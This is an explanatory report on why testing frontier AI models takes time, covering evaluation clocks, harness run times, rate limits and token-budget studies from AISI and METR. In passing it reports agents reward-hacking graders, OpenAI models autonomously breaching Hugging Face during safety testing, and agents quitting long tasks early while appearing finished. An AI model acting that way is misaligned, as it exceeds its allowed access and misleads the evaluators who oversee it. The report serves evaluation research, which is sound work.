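# Evaluation latency in AI: why testing a model can take weeks, and what that means for regulators

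## What an AI evaluation involves and how its speed is measured

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model. An evaluator gives the model an input and scores its response using grading rules. Developers test their own models during training and before release. Outside organisations test them too, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates the most advanced models. Many of these tests look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

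Evaluation latency is the calendar time between a model becoming available to test and a result that someone can act on. It matters because even a correct result can't change a decision that has already been made. Latency includes the hours or days that computers may need to run a test, and the time people need to arrange access, repair broken tasks and check the results.

AI evaluations include capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and safety evaluations. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, by checking whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses these safety results to decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it. Most of the evidence about latency concerns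 capability tests, particularly tests of agents.

### Question-and-answer tests and agent tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way to score them. In a question-and-answer benchmark, each task is a single prompt. The model writes one answer, and a program compares it with an answer key. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, this was the main method for earlier language models. Such a benchmark is quick to run because the answers are short and no question depends on another, so an evaluator can send many at once.

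An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. To fix a login flaw in a piece of software, for example, an agent might read some files, edit one, run the program, see an error and try again. Software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it these tools and manages its steps. Each step has to wait for the result of the one before, so extra computers do little to speed up a single attempt at a task, called a rollout. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, note that agents often consume hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) in one rollout. Agents can also get stuck in loops, which wastes time.

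Agents are also graded differently. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the grade depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The evaluator therefore has to build a small working environment for each task, keep it separate from the others and inspect its state at the end. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes agent tests from its best-practice document on automated evaluation, on the grounds that they raise further problems of reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of sandboxes (the sealed-off computers in which agents work).

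### A running example

Suppose a benchmark has 200 agent tasks and the agent attempts each one six times, so a full evaluation takes 1,200 attempts, or rollouts. This example, used from here on, is invented, but its size is realistic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports six runs per task and about 1,000 runs in all. Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), has 89 tasks with five attempts at each, or 445 rollouts per agent.

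Evaluators repeat each task because an agent that solves it on one attempt may fail it on the next. If an agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time, an evaluator who ran it only once would probably see a failure and record the task as beyond the model. With six independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail drops to 0.8⁶, or about 26%. This matters for dangerous abilities because an attacker can usually try again.

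Repeating each task also reduces random variation in the overall score. With one attempt per task, chance variation between attempts gives the benchmark average a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. Six attempts per task lower that maximum to 1.4 points but require six times as many rollouts. Neither standard error includes the error from choosing these 200 tasks rather than others, which repeats do not reduce.

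### From access to report

Some of the work of an evaluation comes before anyone runs the model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, begins with defining the evaluation's purpose and selecting benchmarks to match. It then covers running the evaluation, followed by analysis and reporting.

Next, the evaluator needs a model to test. Before release, this is a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that may differ from the one the developer finally releases. Outside evaluators often can only send queries and read the outputs, and cannot examine the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. The developer may also set a rate limit, a cap on how much an evaluator may send to the model per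 minute.

Set-up means connecting the checkpoint to the harness, the software that sets up tasks, runs agents on them, and records and grades the results. A new model may respond in formats that the harness was not built to handle. For unreleased models, METR sets up access controls and debugs new behaviour in the connection. When a developer has published a model's weights, so that anyone can run it, METR instead has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks.

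The next step is elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and scaffold so that a test shows what a model can do. METR does this on a small development set of tasks and keeps a larger test set apart, since tuning a scaffold on the test tasks themselves would overstate the model's ability. Much of the work is removing spurious failures, such as those that occur because the scaffold misread a command. Under guidelines from METR (2024), evaluators had to keep finding and fixing spurious failures until none remained. They also had to address every major type of failure, or the top five causes if fixing those kept exposing new ones. This process has no fixed duration, and could take an afternoon for a model that resembles its predecessor and far longer for one that does not.

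Once the scaffold is settled, the evaluator launches the 1,200 rollouts. Each runs until the agent finishes, runs out of time, or uses up its token budget, which is the most text it may process in one rollout. Machines crash during runs of this size, and some tasks turn out to be faulty, so the evaluator has to rerun parts of the batch.

A program can grade a model's output almost instantly. Anthropic describes graders written in code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when an agent finds a valid solution that the programmer did not foresee. A second language model can grade more flexibly, but its verdicts vary and need to be calibrated against human ones. Human experts set the standard of quality but are slow and expensive.

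People review results even when code did the grading, because a score can be too high or too low. An agent may cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task, which evaluators call a reward hack. METR searches for such cases with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores. NIST also recommends reviewing transcripts, the full records of what agents did, and using AI tools to help. If automated checks flagged one rollout in twenty in the running example, reviewers would have 60 transcripts to read, some of them very long.

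Scores can also be too low. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic, which reports the case, also warns that a task is usually broken if a frontier model fails it in all of many attempts.

Finally, the evaluator turns the corrected scores into a finding. METR reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time for each task, and finding where the curve crosses 50%. The whole process typically takes METR at least one to two weeks.

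### Five clocks

"How long does an evaluation take?" has several answers, depending on when the clock starts and stops.

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | the computers start on the tasks | the last rollout ends |
| Turnaround time | an evaluator first gets access | the evaluator has a result it can stand behind |
| Access window | an outside evaluator can first use the model | access ends or the developer releases the model |
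| Publication lag | the developer releases the model | an independent evaluator publishes a result about it |
| Detection lag | the model crosses a danger threshold | a test shows that it has |

Run time depends heavily on how many rollouts run at once. If a rollout in the running example took an hour on average, all 1,200 would take 50 days when run one at a time, or 12 hours when run 100 at a time. Kapoor and colleagues write that a single benchmark could take weeks, referring to rollouts run one at a time.

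OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in 2025 illustrates the differences between several measures of evaluation time. The dates come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public statements that an AI model researched and a person spot-checked. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10 and had preliminary results on August 1, and OpenAI released the model on August 7. METR therefore had access four weeks before release and took about three weeks to reach a preliminary result. Run time may have been a small part of the total, but the dates don't show how long it was. Publication lag was close to zero, since the log on METR's results page dates the GPT-5 entry to within a day of the release.

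Academic research is much slower to appear. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published studies that evaluate AI, uses a default lag of 180 days, which approximates the median time from submission to publication in its sample. The total time from starting a study to publishing it must usually be longer, because researchers have to run the study and write it up before they submit.

Detection lag is the hardest of the five to observe, because nobody knows when a crossing happened until a test reveals it, and perhaps not even then. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats it mathematically, as an average over the crossings that tests catch, and gives a separate probability of missing a crossing completely. Both numbers are necessary, because a testing programme that missed most crossings and caught the rest promptly would have a short average lag and still be a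 poor safeguard.

Public debate often conflates these clocks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* treats as one problem for testers access that has shrunk from weeks to days, the rising computing cost of large tests, and rate-limited connections that several testers have to share. These complaints are related but call for different remedies. If each rollout in the running example used 300,000 tokens and the developer capped traffic at 100,000 tokens a minute, the test would take 60 hours however many machines the evaluator rented. A higher cap would shorten the test, but it would not help an evaluator whose reviewers were still reading transcripts, or one who received the checkpoint three days before launch. As miclchen cautions, access seven days before launch does not imply seven days to evaluate.

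### What a regulator needs results for

A regulator may have to decide whether a model falls under a rule at all. Early rules for advanced AI often relied on the amount of computing used in training, which developers can calculate without testing the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites this measure as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, and instead defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad suite of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Under such a definition, somebody has to test a model to know its legal status, so detection lag becomes the relevant measure of speed. The rule isn't applied to a model until a test shows that it meets the threshold. A broad suite can also miss the danger entirely, since some systems may have dangerous abilities in one area despite poor general scores.

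An evaluation can inform a release decision only if its turnaround time fits inside the access window, with some days left to act on the findings. An evaluator who needs twelve days and gets seven must cut back on tasks, repeats, elicitation or review. Charnock and colleagues report that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. The likely result is a false negative, in which the evaluation misses a dangerous ability that the model has. A longer window delays the release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the findings describe a checkpoint too different from the product.

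Checking whether a company's claims hold is less hurried and can continue after release. The relevant measure of speed is publication lag, because customers and officials have only the company's word until an independent result appears. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Charnock and colleagues stress that evaluators also need continued access to the same version of a model, even after updates have superseded it, to repeat a test independently.

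Evaluators have the least time after an incident. Axios reported in 2026 that OpenAI's models had autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. After such an incident, an authority would want to know within days, or preferably hours, whether the model can do it again and whether a fix works. The relevant measure is turnaround time on a narrow test, which can't be shorter than the test's run time. An evaluator with a working harness and standing access could get fairly close to that limit, but not one who first had to negotiate access.

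The breach also happened before release, which is when the access window closes and publication lag starts. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued in remarks quoted by Axios that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model would already do damage during training or internal tests. If he is right, detection lag can matter weeks before any outside evaluator has a checkpoint to test.

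## Timed benchmark runs: where the hours and weeks go

Run time is the easiest of the five clocks to measure, because computers log when each rollout starts and ends. One of the largest public efforts to shorten it is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a ranking of AI agents that a Princeton-led team described in October 2025. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that many leaderboards lacked the latest models because serial runs, which do one rollout at a time, could take weeks.

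HAL's harness instead runs many rollouts at once, which has cut the time for an evaluation to hours. It rents hundreds of virtual machines (simulated computers in a data centre) from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. For each task, the harness starts a fresh machine, copies in the necessary files and launches the agent. It enforces the benchmark's time limit if there is one, copies the results and logs back, and deletes the machine to stop the rental charges. When one task finishes, the next can start. Each task has its own machine, so a crash in one can't affect another.

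The harness ran 21,730 rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000. The model calls used 2.5 billion tokens in total. The average rollout used about 115,000 tokens and cost just under $2.

"Weeks" and "hours" are rough figures here. Kapoor and colleagues collected timing data, but running hundreds of machines at once distorts it because network traffic, busy servers and rate limits delay rollouts. To get defensible timings, they would have had to run the tasks serially, which would have taken weeks again.

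### Engineering work around the run

Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. Many benchmarks came without a standard harness, each had its own data format, and some depended on old versions of software libraries that conflicted with the agent's. HAL's common interface reduced setup to hours. The team also had to write its own system to manage the virtual machines, because nothing suitable existed.

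Connecting new models caused further delays. Providers offer the same features through incompatible interfaces and count tokens differently. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped a setting that many scaffolds used to tell a model where to stop writing, so developers had to change their code before they could test either model. LiteLLM, a library that connects agents to models from many providers, recognised reasoning models by a pattern that matched only the names of OpenAI's o-series, so evaluators couldn't adjust how much GPT-5 reasoned until someone updated the library. Faults like these appear when a new model comes out, which is when people most want results.

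Some faults lower a score without stopping the run. If an agent hits a rate limit and neither tries again nor reports the error, the harness records a wrong answer and the evaluation finishes on time. Kapoor and colleagues analysed logs from three benchmarks and found that agents had met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) found similar trouble with agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They compared the clicks and keystrokes that agents sent with those that arrived, and found several input errors in widely used tools.

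Other faults inflate the score. The official scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included examples from the test in the agent's instructions. HAL's team noticed only after spending about $1,000 on the affected runs, and had to throw the results away. The longest single delay came from a bug in a logging library called Weave, which took months to fix even though the team could talk directly to Weave's engineers.

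### HAL's pause

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article from April, reported that the team behind Princeton University's *HAL* had paused new model evaluations to work on reliability, meaning how consistently an agent performs when it repeats a task. In mid-November, HAL's website still carried a notice of the pause, and its total of 26,597 rollouts was the same as in April.

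Measuring reliability is expensive because tests must be repeated. The original HAL results mostly came from single runs. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Some of HAL's lead authors have also started a project called CRUX, which gives agents long tasks in the real world. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes its first experiment, in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store.

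One leaderboard went more than six months without adding a model, even though its harness can evaluate an agent in hours. The delay depended on how the team chose to spend its time and money, so faster machines would not have shortened it.

### The lower bound on run time

How short could a run be if nothing went wrong, with no crashes, no reruns and no wait for machines to start? It still couldn't be shorter than its longest rollout, L, because the steps within a rollout have to happen in order. The machines also have to get through all the work. If the rollouts add up to W hours and M machines each handle one at a time, this takes at least W/M hours, even when the work is spread perfectly. Finally, if the rollouts use K tokens in total and the developer allows R tokens an hour, the model needs at least K/R hours to process them. All of these limits apply at once, so the largest sets the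 floor:

run time ≥ max(L, W/M, K/R)

A well-organised run can exceed this floor by only a limited amount. Suppose the rate limit is high enough not to matter, and every machine takes the next waiting rollout as soon as it is free. Every machine is then busy from the beginning until the rollout that finishes last has started, so that rollout starts no later than W/M. It takes at most L, so the whole run takes no longer than W/M + L.

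If each of the 1,200 rollouts in the running example takes two hours, rather than the one hour assumed earlier, the total is 2,400 hours, which is 100 days on one machine or 24 hours on 100 machines. Two hours is realistic for coding tasks. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) used it as the time limit for each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software.

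Suppose also that each rollout uses 10 million tokens, for a total of 12 billion. This is far above HAL's average from 2025, but token budgets have grown since then, and an agent may use tokens rereading much of its own history at every step. Processing 12 billion tokens takes 20 hours at 10 million tokens a minute, or 200 hours (8.3 days) at 1 million a minute.

| Machines | Rate limit (tokens per minute) | Longest rollout | Work divided by machines | Tokens divided by rate limit | Lower bound |
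|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 2 hours | 100 days | 20 hours | 100 days |
| 100 | 10 million | 2 hours | 24 hours | 20 hours | 24 hours |
| 1,200 | 10 million | 2 hours | 2 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 100 | 1 million | 2 hours | 24 hours | 8.3 days | 8.3 days |
| 1,200 | 1 million | 2 hours | 2 hours | 8.3 days | 8.3 days |

Going from 100 machines to 1,200 saves only four hours under the higher rate limit and nothing under the lower one. Each rollout uses about 83,000 tokens a minute at full speed, so a limit of 1 million tokens a minute is enough for 12 rollouts at a time. An evaluator with 100 machines would have to leave 88 idle or run all 100 slowly, and would have even less capacity if several evaluators shared the limit.

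A spending limit works the same way over a longer period. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month even for customers in the highest tier, and that larger evaluations needed special approval. The team estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, would cost about $20,000, or four months of the default limit. HAL skipped the test because it didn't have the budget.

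### Benchmarks with long rollouts

On some benchmarks a single attempt takes most of a day. The clearest case is MLE-bench, in which agents enter 75 past data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. Each attempt runs for 24 hours on one GPU, the type of processor used to train AI models, so one pass through the benchmark takes 1,800 GPU-hours. An evaluator with one GPU would need 75 days. With 75 GPUs the run would take 24 hours, and adding more would not shorten it.

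A higher rate limit wouldn't help. According to figures cited by Hugging Face, OpenAI's o1-preview used about 142 million tokens in one pass, which would take under two and a half hours at 1 million tokens a minute. Most of the work is training models on the GPU, and that takes the same time however quickly the agent writes its code.

Hugging Face also describes PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems. Two newer benchmarks have similar time limits. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) gives agents up to eight hours to make each of 32 programs run faster. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026) gives an agent six hours to build a model of El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific.

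| Benchmark | Rollouts in one pass | Time per rollout | Serial total | Minimum with unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 75 | 24 hours | 75 days | 24 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified, with a two-hour limit | 500 | up to 2 hours | up to 42 days | up to 2 hours |
| *Accelerate Bench* | 32 | up to 8 hours | up to 11 days | up to 8 hours |
| PaperBench | 20 | 12 hours | 10 days | 12 hours |
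| RE-Bench | 7 | up to 8 hours | up to 2.3 days | up to 8 hours |
| *SciExam for ENSO* | 1 | up to 6 hours | up to 6 hours | up to 6 hours |

Where the table says "up to", runs may be shorter because agents can finish early. Extra machines help most when a benchmark has many short tasks. They cut SWE-bench Verified from weeks to two hours, but they don't shorten a single pass through SciExam, which is one long task. If evaluators move towards fewer and longer tasks, as CRUX has, they will save less time by running tasks in parallel, although they can still run repeats at the same time.

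### Why measured runs take longer

The longest run time reported here comes from a question-and-answer test that involved no agents. In *A2Eval*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 24,519 questions from ten benchmarks to models that interpret images and video for robots. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large model, took 412.9 hours on eight GPUs, which is more than 17 days, or about a minute per question. The "Instruct" version, which doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers, took 56.0 hours.

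The 17 days depended as much on the set-up as on the test. The team ran the models with a batch size of one, but a GPU can usually answer many questions faster by processing several at once. The questions are also independent of each other, so the same work would take less than two days if it were split across 80 GPUs. The team instead reduced the time to 89.4 hours by removing 85% of the questions.

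Adding machines doesn't always shorten a run in proportion. OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks in which agents use ordinary desktop software. In *UI-Evol*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that it took about 10 hours on one machine, even with agents limited to 15 steps per task. They wanted to repeat every experiment three times, because scores varied between runs with identical settings, so they spread the tasks over 30 cloud machines. The run time fell to 2.5 hours, whereas a perfect split would have taken 20 minutes.

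Long rollouts probably don't explain the gap, since the average task took only about 100 seconds. Setup time may have contributed, because each cloud machine had to download the desktop environment before it could start. The division of tasks may have too, because the team gave every machine an equal share in advance and the run lasted until the slowest one finished. The original OSWorld software can also run several virtual machines on one computer, so the 10 hours may already have included some parallel running.

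A simple model divides the run time into a fixed part, which more machines can't shorten, and a part that the machines share equally. The model fits both measurements if the fixed part is about 2.2 hours and the shared part about 7.8. Doubling the number of machines to 60 would then save only eight minutes, so an evaluator in that position would do better to find out what is causing the fixed part.

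Some of the delay within a rollout comes from the environment, meaning the simulated websites, software or people that the agent deals with. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used existing logs to work out the environment's share of total evaluation time. The share was about 34% on WebArena, where agents use simulated websites, and 41% on tau2-bench, where a second language model plays the customer. Even if the agent's own model answered instantly, WebArena would run at most 2.9 times as fast and tau2-bench 2.4 times. Using a faster model as the customer could reduce the tau2-bench share.

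These shares come from a single set of logs for each benchmark, and other measurements give different shares. When Aggarwal and colleagues timed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a selection of OSWorld tasks, the environment accounted for about 13 of the average task's 90 seconds. They then built a much faster connection between the agent and the desktop, which cut the 13 seconds to a third of a second, but the average task then took 99 seconds. The agent was now receiving screenshots before programs had time to respond, so it had to wait and request another. In one case it opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot taken before the window appeared, and requested a second one almost six seconds later.

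Run time also depends heavily on the model, and a model's size is a poor predictor of it. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 324 planning tasks with almost no environment delay and ran 13 models on it using eight GPUs. The run times ranged from 2 to 28 hours. The slowest model had 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), while one with 397 billion finished in about 10 hours. The slower model wrote roughly four times as much text per task but solved only a tenth of the tasks. An evaluator who receives an unfamiliar checkpoint may therefore have to try a few tasks before estimating how long the whole test will take.

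### Time outside the clock

Published timings often exclude delays that evaluators still have to wait through. In *CUA-Speedrun*, the clock starts when the agent receives its instructions and stops when it finishes, so preparing the machine and grading the result don't count. The six hours in *SciExam for ENSO* exclude time lost to used-up quotas and temporary faults at the model's provider. *Accelerate Bench* leaves out runs that such faults interrupted. These exclusions make sense for comparing agents, since a slow server isn't the agent's fault. However, a six-hour test can take longer than six hours, and the published limit doesn't show how much longer.

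These run times exclude human work, such as arranging access and reviewing transcripts. METR typically needs one to two weeks for about 1,000 runs, while 1,200 two-hour rollouts could finish in a day on 100 machines. These figures describe different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure human work. But it does suggest that an evaluator who already has plenty of machines and a high rate limit would gain little from a faster run.

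Timings also go out of date quickly. Aggarwal and colleagues warn that theirs depend on the speed of each provider's service at the time, which the provider can change. Benchmarks change too. In 2025, Zhang, Liu and colleagues' GPT-4o agent completed about 20% of OSWorld's tasks. By 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored above 90% on the selection Aggarwal and colleagues used, which left little room to tell the best models apart, and a harder version, OSWorld 2.0, had appeared. At its highest tested reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra took 127 seconds per task on the old benchmark and 1,237 on the new one. Anyone who planned an access window using the old figure would have allowed about a tenth of the time needed.

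## Experiments with larger compute budgets

Tests of stronger models tend to take longer for two reasons. Evaluators replace tasks once models solve nearly all of them, and the harder replacements usually involve more steps. Newer models can also keep making progress late in a run, where an older model would have got stuck, so an evaluator who stops early misses more of what they can do. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* draws a similar distinction about the rising cost of running models, which complete larger tasks and may also use more computing on each task relative to what a human would cost. If they do, even a familiar benchmark may need longer runs when a new model comes out.

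Until recently, a larger token budget mostly added cost, because many agents stopped improving early when they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that this had begun to change with models from around November 2025. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Each doubling of the budget raised the models' success rates in AISI's tests by roughly the same amount.

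### AISI's study of larger budgets

In July, AISI published *More compute, more capability*, a broader study covering cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. It examines test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a task rather than during training. The researchers measured each model's performance at increasing token budgets, which produced a curve instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

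In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five public benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without it. When an agent's history grew too long, a summary replaced the older parts. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended if the agent kept repeating itself.

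The team recorded how many tokens each agent had used when it first reached its best result, so one long run could supply a result for every smaller budget. For example, a success after 8 million tokens counts as a success for a budget of 10 million and a failure for a budget of 5 million.

On AISI's own cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. Models solved about 8% of these tasks only at 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. The gains on public benchmarks varied much more.

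| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Larger budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
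| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts at the top of the usual range. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. Most of that gain must have come within the largest published budgets. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and the gain differed greatly between models.

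HealthBench is the clearest exception, with all six models stopping improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, which a model writing 80 tokens a second could produce in just over three minutes. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and a model giving medical advice has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues don't rule out other explanations, including a scaffold that doesn't suit the benchmark or a grader that can't detect further improvement.

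Other studies have also found cases where more tokens added little. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint international testing exercise, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely improved one model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Both limits were below the level where AISI's late successes appeared. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents did not succeed more often when they used more tokens. That comparison doesn't show what a higher cap would do, because agents also use more tokens when a task is hard or they are stuck.

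### Longer tasks and higher time horizons

AISI also examined how the necessary budget grows with the length of a task. It took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and found the fewest tokens that any tested agent had needed to solve each one. The result was approximately a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

An agent needs between 5 and 10 times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. The pattern held even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, which suggests that long tasks need many tokens even when agents waste few. Individual tasks vary considerably around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

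AISI illustrates the trend with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week's work. These round figures are too steep to match the exponent. An hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the figures imply roughly 1,000 times as many. The exponent is therefore the safer guide when comparing tasks.

The budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which AISI calculates for an 80% success rate rather than the usual 50%. For the most advanced models, the estimate on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. Another recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

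Progress also looks faster at the larger budget. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If the same ratio applied to the earlier estimate, the horizon would double about every three months.

The 14-hour estimate is rough. In May, AISI kept its 2.5-million-token cap even though it knew the cap understated what models could do. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate their horizons, because the test had too few long tasks. The later analysis used a statistical method that can produce an estimate from such data, but that estimate still relies on too few long tasks.

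AISI calculated the low-budget scores by cutting off long runs afterwards, which may also exaggerate the difference, because an agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might have used them more efficiently. METR (2026) raises this problem in a July note on measuring ability against expenditure, and says that the size of the effect is unclear. Even so, the successes at 50 million tokens are real, and a test capped at 2.5 million under the same conditions would have missed them.

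The token cap can't be the only thing limiting agents on long tasks. Between the two estimates, the budget rose 20-fold but the horizon rose only sevenfold. Under the power law, the horizon would have risen at least 20-fold if tokens were the only obstacle.

### How a low cap gives false reassurance

When an agent runs out of tokens, the test harness records a failure, just as it does when the agent doesn't know how to proceed. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap removes successes on the longest tasks first, and those may matter most in a test for dangerous abilities. *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A quick test capped at 10 million would have wrongly suggested that no model could carry out the attack.

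Repeating a test with a capped token budget only makes an evaluator more confident in a score that is too low, because the cap biases every result downward. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

Readers of a published score often can't tell whether this has happened. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks, including developers' announcements and leaderboards. They found that 69% gave no token budget and 77% gave no time limit.

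METR suggests that if performance levels off at a modest budget, evaluators can report the score at that budget, but if it keeps rising, they need to report how it changes with spending. METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which human workers become more cost-effective than agents. With this measure, evaluators don't have to choose one budget in advance, but they do have to test both humans and agents over a range of budgets.

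AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model complete harder tasks. These budgets will probably change between model generations. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that performance eventually levelled off as the budget increased in every release period it examined. But the largest useful budget grew over time, so a cap that was generous for one generation could be too low for the next.

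Raising the cap also doesn't help if the agent stops early. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a language model, but joelbkr reports in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that several models stopped after two to four hours on average. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) removed the time limits from 222 tasks and asked agents to work for set periods instead. When asked to work for the longest period set for each task, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about 30% of that period. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the instructions much more closely, although in 14 of 158 reviewed runs it appeared to finish and then slept. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do in ten hours therefore need to check that it worked for the full time.

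### Run time at 50 million tokens per rollout

The running example has so far assumed 10 million tokens per rollout. At 50 million, its 1,200 rollouts would use up to 60 billion tokens. That would take 4.2 days at the higher rate limit of 10 million tokens a minute, up from 20 hours, and about 42 days at the lower limit of 1 million. An evaluator with two weeks of access could finish the test at the higher limit but would complete only a third of it at the lower one.

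AISI runs tests on this scale. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. If every run used its full budget, the total would be almost 27 billion tokens, which would take nearly two days at the higher rate limit and 19 days at the lower one.

These are maximum times, since many runs end early. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost around $10 and the most expensive just under $60. If rollouts in the running example used a sixth of their budget on average, the test would take 17 hours or 7 days, depending on the rate limit. The evaluator can't count on this, because a model that keeps working on tasks it can't solve will use more of the budget.

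Evaluators can also save time by running fewer repeats at the highest budget. In April, AISI ran some older models on *The Last Ones* about 15 times with up to 10 million tokens, but about five times with up to 100 million. The longer runs could reveal late successes, but having fewer of them made the measured success rate less precise.

Even with no rate limit, a long rollout takes time because a model writes one token after another. It reads much faster because it can process many tokens of existing text at once. Most of an agent's token use is reading. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that coding agents' costs come mainly from feeding the same material back into the model at every step. If an agent with a budget of 50 million tokens writes 2 million of them and reads the rest, the writing takes 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours, at 80 tokens a second. This is a serial floor, a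 minimum that extra machines can't lower, and it excludes the time the agent spends reading and waiting for its tools.

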